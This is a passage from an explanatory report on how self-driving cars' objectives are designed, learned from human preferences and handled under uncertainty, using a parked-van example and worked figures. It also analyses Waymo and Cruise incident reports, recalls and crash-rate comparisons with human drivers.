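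The remaining labels show that the difficulty is in comparing trajectories that differ only in progress. The *DriveCritic* author preferred the human drive in 60.4% of those pairs, compared with 91.7% of pairs that differed in both lane keeping and progress. The choice of speed at the van is also between trajectories that differ only in progress.

Averaging can hide disagreement even if researchers keep every answer. If half the raters always want the car to slow for the van and half never do, the Bradley–Terry model gives both speeds the same reward, as it would if every rater were indifferent. More answers from the same people would make that estimate more precise without revealing the two groups. Designers would have to record who gave each answer and fit a separate model to each group. They would then have to decide whose judgement the car should follow.

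Raters can also choose only among the trajectories they see. If every trajectory passes the van at 11 m/s or more, raters cannot show a preference for 9 m/s. Yang and colleagues warn that preference training may achieve little if the pairs do not show meaningful trade-offs, such as those involving comfort and safety. Even with good options, a rater who watches five seconds of driving does not arrive late, feel the braking or face the risk of injury.

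### Whose preferences should the car learn?

Some developers fit a policy to one person instead of averaging over many. Yang and colleagues describe Drive My Way, which adapts a vision-language-action model to an individual's driving habits and spoken or written wishes. Song and colleagues discuss StyleDrive, which adjusts a benchmark's scoring rules to different driving styles. Another system, TrajHF, trains a trajectory generator to match human driving styles, but Shang and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly consider safety.

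Personalisation is easiest to defend when only the passenger bears the consequences, such as in how gently the car pulls away from an empty junction. It is harder to defend at the parked van. Suppose p is 0.003 and C is 1,000 seconds, so the car should slow down because p × C is 3. If a passenger in a hurry values each second three times as much, the same collision is equivalent to only 333 seconds of that passenger's time, so p × C falls to 1 and the car passes at 12 m/s. The pedestrian then faces more danger even though the passenger has expressed no view about pedestrians.

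A fixed limit of 0.001 on the probability of a collision would make the car slow for the van whichever passenger is inside. Some conflict would remain, because the car may still take more risk within the limit when its passenger is in a hurry.

People who drive themselves already make such choices, within the law, which is a reason to respect passengers' wishes about comfort and pace. But a pedestrian hidden behind the van has no say in those wishes. A preference for extra caution is less objectionable, since its main downside for others is delay.

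## Acting while the objective remains uncertain

Designers can write an objective by hand, infer it from driving records or fit it to people's ratings, and still doubt that it is right. They usually choose the single best estimate and have the car plan with it. They can instead give the car a probability for each reward function that fits the evidence, so that it can account for their uncertainty when planning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to get these probabilities, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it using a person's demonstrations.

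### Two possible values of C

Suppose the designers think that C is 100 seconds with probability 0.9 and 10,000 seconds with probability 0.1. With p = 0.01, the expected costs at the parked van are:

| Speed | Cost if C = 100 | Cost if C = 10,000 | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 6.00 s | 105.00 s | 15.90 s |
| 9 m/s | 6.67 s | 6.67 s | 6.67 s |

A planner that uses only the most likely value of C keeps the car at 12 m/s. One that minimises either the average cost or the cost under the worst value of C slows down. Slowing down unnecessarily adds 0.67 seconds to the cost, while driving on when C is 10,000 adds about 98 seconds. Slowing down therefore has the lower average cost unless the probability that C is 10,000 is below about 0.7%.

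The expected cost of passing at 12 m/s is 5 + p × C, so averaging over the two values of C gives the same result as planning with their mean, 1,090. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) notes that, in general, maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function. This makes the average easy to compute. However, a planner that treats C as exactly 1,090 assigns no value to learning more about it, much as QMDP assigns no value to looking behind the van.

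### The value of asking

Designers can let the car weigh the benefit of asking by treating C as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP. Asking a question is then an action, and the answer is an observation.

If the car knew C before it reached the van, it would pass at 12 m/s nine times in ten and slow down otherwise. It would average 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6.67 = 6.07 seconds, compared with 6.67 seconds if it always slowed down. Knowing C therefore saves 0.6 seconds on average, so a question that delays the car by more than that is not worth asking on the road.

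The answer also has to be reliable. If the person gives the wrong value 2% of the time, the saving falls to about 0.39 seconds. If they are wrong more than about 6% of the time, the car should slow down whatever they say, so there is no benefit in asking.

The same answer is more useful if the car can reuse it. The car recovers the 20 seconds spent on a question after passing about 33 similar vans, and a fleet that passes a million vans a day would save about 167 hours of travel each day. This is a reason to ask such questions during development, when nobody is waiting in traffic.

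A better plan can also make the question unnecessary. The contingency plan that starts at 9 m/s and speeds up if the view is clear has an expected cost of 5.88 seconds for either value of C. This is lower than the expected cost of either fixed speed, so the car should choose the contingency plan whatever the answer.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to reward functions that designers write by hand. A designer writes a proxy reward, tries it in some situations and keeps it if the robot behaves well. The proxy is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but it may be weak evidence of what the designer wants in others. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward was designed in clear weather and may omit the need to slow down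 on a wet road.

The method assumes that the true reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of features, w · f(ξ), such as travel time and collisions. Let M be the situations in which the designer tested the proxy, and let f̄ be the average features of the driving that the proxy produces there. The probability that a designer whose true weights are w would write this proxy is

P(proxy | w, M) = exp(β w · f̄) / Z(w)

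Z(w) is the sum of the same expression over every proxy the designer could have written. This is the noisy-rationality formula, with β now measuring how good people are at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each set of true weights:

P(w | proxy, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · f̄) / Z(w)

Suppose the designers wrote C = 100, their only other option was C = 10,000, and β = 1 per second. The table shows what the car should conclude if it initially gave C = 10,000 a probability of 0.1.

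| Where the designers tested the proxy | Chance of writing 100 if C = 100 | Chance of writing 100 if C = 10,000 | Updated probability of C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with no hidden pedestrians | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Van with p = 0.001 | 83% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| Van with p = 0.01 | 66% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Van with p = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |

With either proxy, the car drives at 12 m/s on the street without pedestrians and slows down at a van with p = 0.1, so neither test shows which value of C the designers meant. In both cases, the car should keep its original doubt about C and slow down when it later meets a van with p = 0.01. A car that took the proxy literally would pass that van at 12 m/s.

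Calculating Z(w) is difficult because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of proxies or replace the calculation with one from maximum-entropy IRL. In the second method, the robot treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in the tests as if it were β demonstrations from a person.

### The Lavaland experiments

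Once it has a posterior, the robot needs a way to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible weights and choose the trajectory with the best result under the worst of them:

best trajectory = arg max over ξ of [min over w of w · f(ξ)]

They also tried a stricter version that finds the worst weights separately at every step of the trajectory, and it worked substantially better in their tests. They suggest this is because the whole-trajectory version needs a single sampled w that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not include one.

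The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The map used to design the reward was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalise. They measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest tests, the robot could recognise lava as a separate type of terrain, but it sometimes drove through lava when it followed the proxy literally. With inverse reward design, the robot inferred that the design stage had provided no evidence about lava and went round it. In another version, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. The two sensors had always agreed during design, so the robot could not tell which sensor's readings the designer meant to reward, and it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

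The harder tests gave the robot 50 numerical measurements of each square instead of a label. With the method, the robot still entered lava less often when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. When the reward used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. This case is closer to driving, where the reward depends on what the perception software recognises.

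These results come from small grid worlds in which nothing else moves. The planner also avoids anything unfamiliar, harmful or not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### One reward for each situation

If a proxy is only evidence about the situations where someone tested it, designers don't need to find one formula that works everywhere. In the method of Ratner and colleagues, they write a separate proxy for each environment, and the program multiplies the likelihoods:

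P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, M₁) × P(proxy₂ | w, M₂) × …

A designer could choose weights that work at the parked van, then different ones for a merge, without checking either set in the other scene.

Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing a single reward for all of them, in a grid world and in a task with a robot arm. With separate rewards, people took 51.4% less time on average, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the reward lost compared with acting on the true objective. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, as most streets do. But the grid-world study measured how well people could express a known objective, because the researchers showed participants the behaviour to aim for. Designers of a self-driving car also have to decide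 what good behaviour is.

### Choosing the most informative test scene

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let the program choose which scene the designer should look at next. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the scenes chosen so far.
2. The program updates its belief about the true weights with the formula from inverse reward design, using 500 sampled sets of weights.
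3. It draws 64 possible new scenes and estimates how much each would reduce its uncertainty.
4. It shows the designer the most informative scene, and the designer revises the reward or writes one for that scene alone.

The program measures uncertainty by entropy, H, and calculates

information gain = H(now) − expected H(after the designer's next answer)

In the van example, the initial uncertainty about C is 0.47 bits. Testing a street with no hidden pedestrians provides no information about C, while testing a van with p = 0.01 provides 0.14 bits and testing one with p = 0.001 provides 0.22 bits. The less dangerous van is more informative because a designer with C = 100 has a clearer preference there. At p = 0.01, the two speeds differ by only 0.67 seconds for that designer, who could easily write the wrong value.

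He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway, past two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted terms, including speed, lane position and distance from other vehicles. The program chose from about 274,000 possible scenes, and the researchers evaluated the resulting rewards on scenes from a separate set of about 91,000.

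The experiments compared the most informative scenes with random ones and with the hardest ones, in which vehicles and cones were closest to the car. In the first experiment, a program with known true reward weights stood in for the designer. Over six random starting scenes, the informative scenes led to lower regret than either alternative, and the differences were statistically significant. Some of the most informative scenes looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, but the car still crashed under the current reward.

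The second experiment involved 14 robotics experts and produced 36 reward designs. The researchers had no true reward to compare with, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding, uncomfortable control and leaving the road. The informative scenes led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour worse in these scenes than in the hard ones, which suggests the method found more of the reward's weaknesses. Some of the worst-rated trajectories, such as near misses with another vehicle, broke none of the seven rules.

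This is the most direct driving evidence for the approach, but it has limits. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the other vehicles drove at constant speed without reacting to the car. The violation count treats a moment of harsh steering the same as a moment of collision. Choosing each scene took about four minutes of computing, which is acceptable for office work but too slow for use while driving. The program can choose only from scenes someone has included, so it would never show the designer a hidden pedestrian if the simulator had none.

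### Asking about several environments at once

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends an earlier method in which people choose among several reward functions in one environment. The new method groups environments into batches and has people answer the same question for each environment in a batch, because a reward function that works well in one may work badly in another.

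In a 12 × 12 grid world, the earlier method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 belief updates but never identified the reward exactly. With batches, the program identified it after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. It needed 10 when each batch had ten environments, because one question then produced ten answers. When Liampas introduced new features gradually, the program needed about 40 updates to reach the best performance.

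Liampas also tested planners that act cautiously while they learn. The best one maximised the average reward minus its variance. When it had little information about the reward, it almost halved the variance of the result in the test with new features. But the robot often stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that an extreme penalty on variance could make a robot choose an action that is certain to do harm over one whose effects are uncertain. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer them.

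### Balancing the average and the worst objectives

Planning for the average objective can ignore an unlikely but very demanding one, while planning for the worst can stop a car from doing anything useful. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return)

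where λ is between 0 and 1. Both terms are taken over the reward posterior. CVaR therefore covers the worst fraction of possible objectives, not the worst things that could happen on the road. The return for each objective is already an average over those outcomes.

Suppose the probability of C = 10,000 at the van is only 0.5%. The mean of C is then 149.5 seconds, so passing at 12 m/s has an average cost of about 6.50 seconds, less than the 6.67 seconds at 9 m/s. In the worst 5% of the posterior, C = 10,000 has probability 0.1, so the average cost at 12 m/s is 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.9 seconds. The car slows down unless λ is above about 0.98, so even a small weight on the worst objectives is enough to change its speed.

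Brown and colleagues sample reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy by linear programming, which is fast enough for problems with thousands of states. In one test, the policy determined when to replace machine parts in a factory. Doing nothing had a low average cost but could be very expensive. The policy never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier.

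In the other test, a robot on a grid saw one demonstration that stayed on white squares, which left the penalty for red squares uncertain. Two versions of the robot planned for the worst objectives (λ = 0) but chose different routes because they measured results differently. The version that judged each policy by its own return took a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. The version that compared each policy with the demonstrator avoided red completely.

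BROIL did better than two earlier methods in the grid test, but Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies on the same posterior that BROIL used for planning, so the comparison does not show what happens if the posterior is wrong. They also state that the method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to problems with continuous states and unknown dynamics, which are closer to driving.

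### Few tests on driving

Few recent driving studies test planning with a distribution over the car's own objective. Studies with similar-sounding aims often address a different uncertainty. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) models the whole distribution of returns but takes the reward function as given. *SocialTraj* (2025) updates a posterior over a reward parameter as new movements arrive. However, that parameter describes how another driver balances safety, efficiency and comfort, so it helps the car predict that driver but does not specify what the car should value.

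One obstacle is the amount of computation Bayesian IRL requires. Brown and colleagues note that it usually has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to evaluate possible rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents its method as a step towards solving larger problems.

### When the true objective is not among the candidates

A car can become confident in the wrong objective if the right one is missing from its list. Suppose people's true value of C is 1,000 seconds, but the designers include only 100 and 10,000. At a van with p = 0.001, people prefer 12 m/s because the expected loss is 6 seconds, compared with 6.67 seconds at 9 m/s. Each such choice raises the odds in favour of C = 100 by a factor of more than 3,000. The car then passes a van with p = 0.01 at 12 m/s, although the true expected loss is 15 seconds. Observing more choices at the first van would only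 make the car more certain that C = 100.

A continuous range of values would solve this problem, but the reward may also be missing a feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect their method to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if a robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, a weighted sum of those values would probably not capture what the designer wants.

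He and Dragan partly address this by letting designers add a feature at any time. The program then recalculates its belief from all the earlier proxies, with the new feature included. This helps only after somebody notices that the feature is missing.

Designers can also keep some limits separate from the learned objective. A maximum collision probability of 0.001 would make the car slow down at the van, where p = 0.01, even if it had become certain that C was 100. Such a limit protects people only from the kinds of harm it covers.

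### When objectives have no common scale

Averaging 100 and 10,000 makes sense because both are in seconds, but some competing views about driving have no shared unit. One person may want the car to minimise total expected cost, while another thinks it must never expose a pedestrian to an avoidable risk above a fixed limit. Philosophers call doubt about which view is right moral uncertainty. Bhargava and Kim applied the idea to self-driving cars in 2017, in work that *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites.

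One approach is to give each view a credence, the probability that it is correct, and maximise the weighted sum of their scores. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on the scale of each score. Suppose the first view uses C = 100 and favours 12 m/s at the van over 9 m/s by 0.67 seconds. The second has a risk limit of 0.001, so it gives 12 m/s a penalty of k and 9 m/s no penalty. If each view has a credence of 0.5, the car slows to 9 m/s when k is above 0.67. But the second view is a rule about what is forbidden, so it doesn't determine whether k should be 0.5 or a million.

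Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods that give each view influence in proportion to its credence, whatever scale it uses. In one of these, variance voting, the car chooses the action with the highest total of

credence × (Q − μ) / σ

Q is the action's value under one view, and μ is the average value of all the available actions. σ² is the variance of those values, averaged over the situations the car meets.

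Suppose one scene in 100 has a parked van. In the other 99, the second view rates the two speeds equally and the first favours 12 m/s by 1.67 seconds. Then σ is about 0.83 for the first view and 0.05k for the second. At the van, the first view adds 0.40 times its credence to the score for 12 m/s, and the second adds 10 times its credence to the score for 9 m/s. The arbitrary number k cancels out, and the car slows down if the second view's credence is above about 4%.

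The outcome now depends on the mix of scenes. If every scene had a parked van, the car would slow down only if the credence in the second view were above 50%. A pedestrian's protection would then depend partly on how many other vans the car passes, which is hard to justify morally.

Another method, Nash voting, gives each view the same budget of votes to spend during a task. Ecoffet and Lehman found that it can ignore how much is at stake and can exclude a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable, they note, because Arrow's theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without letting one voter decide everything. Their tests used versions of the trolley problem in simple grid worlds.

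Ranking the objectives avoids having to put them on a common scale. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, train a simulated car with ranked objectives and report fewer collisions and more successful drives than with two methods that do not use the ranking. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) similarly ranks whole moral theories and allows ties between them. But people who disagree about the theories may also disagree about how to rank them.

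Some philosophers reject this approach entirely. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that people should do what morality actually requires, whatever they believe it requires. If uncertainty changed what people ought to do, she argues, then someone convinced of a false moral view would be blameless, which she denies. Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, defends treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, and considers the worry that people may also be uncertain about how to handle their uncertainty.

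Harman's view does little to help a programmer choose a formula, because the programmer does not know which moral view is true. But it is a useful warning about responsibility. A company that gave C = 10,000 a probability of 0.1% without good reason could not excuse the resulting injuries by showing that its car had correctly maximised the average.

### When no action is a safe default

Cautious planners need a fallback option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the worst-case rule's choice depends on the reference point from which it measures rewards. Relative to driving at 9 m/s, passing the van at 12 m/s gains 0.67 seconds if C is 100 and loses 98.33 seconds if C is 10,000, so the rule chooses 9 m/s. Relative to driving at 12 m/s, slowing to 9 m/s loses 0.67 seconds if C is 100 and gains 98.33 seconds if C is 10,000. Slowing down could then score below zero, while staying at 12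 m/s always scores zero, so the rule chooses 12 m/s.

The rule therefore selects its reference action unless another action is better under every candidate objective. BROIL has the same weakness if it compares the car with human drivers, puts all the weight on the worst objectives, and learns from drivers who pass vans at 12 m/s.

In Lavaland, the researchers could use the robot's starting position as the reference, so a very uncertain robot would try to stay where it was. Staying still is safe on a grid with no traffic, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Using the average behaviour from the design tests as the reference worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. That similarity is least likely to hold when a car meets something new.

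A fail-safe trajectory like Pek's is a better default in traffic than stopping, but computing one requires assumptions about which harms matter and which manoeuvres are acceptable. A car can also ask a person for help, although people make mistakes too, as a remote assistant did in Austin. If the car is moving when it asks, it needs a safe way to wait for the answer.

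## What incidents and crash records show

When a self-driving car does something dangerous, it may have misjudged what was in front of it, what would happen next or what mattered most. Public records sometimes show which of these errors it made. In the United States, these records come mainly from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Most of the cases below involve Waymo.

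### A rule about buses and a new predictor

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

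Waymo explained the cause of such incidents in a report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. Cars began to behave this way only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. The feature itself predated that release.

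The failure therefore involved both prediction and the objective. In a made-up example, a planner gives holding up a bus a penalty of 10 and passing it illegally a penalty of 2. If q is the estimated probability that the car is holding up the bus, the car passes when 10q is above 2, or q is above 0.2. The car waits if its predictor puts q at 0.1, but with the same penalties it passes the bus if a new predictor puts q at 0.5. Tests with the old predictor would not have revealed that a penalty of 2 was far too low. The first section described a similar car, whose two wrong values cancelled out until engineers changed its predictor.

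Waymo's planner may not use weights like these, but its fix is consistent with the example, in which a penalty above 10 for passing would make the car wait for any value of q. After the update, the car no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo did not say whether the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones, so it is unclear how much the predictor was at fault.

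Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked the behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported higher local counts, with 20 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. Some of these incidents may have had another cause, and others may not have led to a citation.

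### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The car and the vehicle behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

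The car was uncertain about the current state of the road and reasonably stopped and asked, so this does not look like the defect in the recall. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not establish why the worker was wrong, how likely the car's software considered the signals to be active, or whether the car could have rejected the answer.

The last two points matter a great deal. Suppose the software had put the probability of active signals at 0.95, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

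(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.28

A car that treated the answer as an instruction would go, but one that treated it as evidence would still estimate a 28% chance that children were crossing under the bus's protection, and could wait or ask somebody else. If the initial estimate were 50%, the same answer would lower it to 2%, and the case for waiting would depend much more on how the designers weighed delay against harm.

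Five other vehicles also broke the law by passing the bus. A driving policy trained to imitate that morning's traffic would have learned to pass school buses. A car that inferred hidden facts from other drivers' behaviour could also have taken the passing traffic as evidence that the signals were off.

### Whether the fix worked

The Austin school district recorded its 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo tested its software around the district's buses that month. By 20 January the count had reached 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

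On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

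Both statements can be true because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the query came almost a year after the update. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the four months after the update, most would have come after it, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to about 6. The public cannot make this calculation with the real figures because the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

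Even a lower rate would not show that the fix was adequate, because an update that removed the cause should have brought such incidents close to zero. NHTSA is also asking what caused the later incidents. Some may resemble the one on 12 January, which a change in the car's priorities would not necessarily have prevented.

Waymo's reply is hard to interpret too. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it. Waymo found the first event it traced to the defect through its own monitoring, and that event did not lead to a citation. Schools also close for the summer, so the months since March included fewer stopped buses than the same number of term-time months.

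### Three accounts of a collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo described the event in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). NHTSA set out what it knew in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and NTSB did the same in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

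| | Waymo | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the girl came from | behind a tall, stopped SUV | behind a double-parked SUV | out of the last car in a queue of five, then between it and the SUV ahead |
| Surroundings | not described | drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles | a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one |
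| Car's speed | about 17 mph, then under 6 mph at impact | not given | 17 mph before braking, no impact speed |
| Main question | how a human driver would have done | whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time | the probable cause, still open |

Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, which it did not name, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo (2022) had presented a method for modelling an attentive driver's response time. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) published a newer model of human drivers in June 2026, in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo and three for Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) calls the newer model a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver" and uses it to assess its own cars. The 14 mph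 figure may still be correct, but Waymo built the model behind it and benefits from the comparison.

The comparison also leaves out the effect of approaching more slowly. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car approaching at 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl.

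If the human driver in the model also approached at 17 mph, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 14² = 93. With the same late reaction, a driver approaching at 11 mph would have hit the girl at about 5 mph, roughly the speed at which the Waymo car hit her. The model supports the claim that the Waymo car reacted faster than a person. If both braked at 6 m/s², the difference in impact speed corresponds to reacting about a third of a second earlier. The model does not show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed beside a school at drop-off time, which is NHTSA's question.

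This calculation leaves out that a slower car would have been further back when the girl ran out. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done more harm.

The local news site Santa Monica Next infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably broken the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left the 15 mph zone less than two seconds before the impact. But the car had recently turned onto the street from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and neither agency has said it was speeding.

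As with the parked van, an outsider cannot tell from the car's speed of 17 mph whether it underestimated the danger, gave too little weight to hitting a child, or made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The public documents include neither the car's estimate of the danger nor the weights it gave to possible outcomes. NHTSA plans to examine how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools, which could help distinguish a mistake about conditions on the street from a decision about how much caution to take there.

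### When stopping or pulling over does harm

A fallback can fail because the car's software misclassifies what has just happened. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In the recall that followed, Cruise said its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, but here it was safe only if the software had classified the collision correctly.

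In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately. It moved to the kerb only after a remote worker had called the emergency services and given it directions. Waiting for directions before moving gives a person the chance to notice what the sensors missed, if someone is available to answer.

During a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets, and the company temporarily suspended its service. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and delays in answering them added to the congestion.

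Such a system can fall behind quickly. Suppose 40 workers can each answer two questions a minute, or 80 in total. On a normal day the cars send 20 questions a minute and get answers at once. If a power failure raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After five minutes, 600 questions are waiting, and a car joining the queue waits seven and a half minutes. Each car's decision to stop and ask may be reasonable by itself, but a planner that evaluates one car at a time will not account for the combined effect of hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason.

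### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Single incidents do not show how often a fleet causes harm, so researchers divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a rate for human drivers. Waymo's *New Study* announced a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that makes this comparison for 11 types of crash. The researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, worked for Waymo. They used 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, and adjusted the human benchmark to match the locations, road types and vehicle types. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than the benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

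By December 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) also reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the company's claim to be safer than human drivers. Small faults in the benchmark would probably not explain differences this large.

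The comparison with human drivers is less certain for minor collisions. Waymo reports on its safety pages that 43% of its collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. It says nobody can yet reliably estimate how often human drivers have such collisions. People often don't report them, while a robotaxi's sensors record them. Injury crashes are therefore a better basis for comparison, although there are fewer of them.

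Outsiders also depend on the companies for mileage figures. A standing order from NHTSA requires operators to report crashes involving automated cars, but not to publish how far the cars have driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, but the public cannot calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

### What the average leaves out

The school-bus defect would not have changed Waymo's crash rate, because it caused no collisions. The violations were also rare per mile driven. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly 2 million miles a week, or about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A more useful rate would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo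 recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), but he gave no rate for the cars or human drivers in that statement. Even if the car in Austin in January was better than the drivers on that street, it could still have broken the law sometimes.

Total crashes can also fall while one kind of crash becomes more common. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes on certain roads, five of them beside school buses, and a self-driving fleet in their place has 200, ten of them beside school buses. The fleet's operator could truthfully report an 80% reduction, even though crashes beside school buses, where children may be getting off, had doubled.

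Rare hazards may not appear in the statistics until the fleet has driven many more miles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records Waymo's May 2026 recall of software that could let its cars drive onto flooded roads. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records another Waymo recall a month later, for software that could let the cars enter construction zones on freeways. Deaths are also too rare for a quick comparison with human drivers. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet drove 200 million miles without a death, engineers could be 95% confident only that its rate was below 1.5 per 100 million, so it could still be worse than human drivers. The software also changes during those miles, as it did in August 2025, so older miles may be poor evidence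 about the current version.

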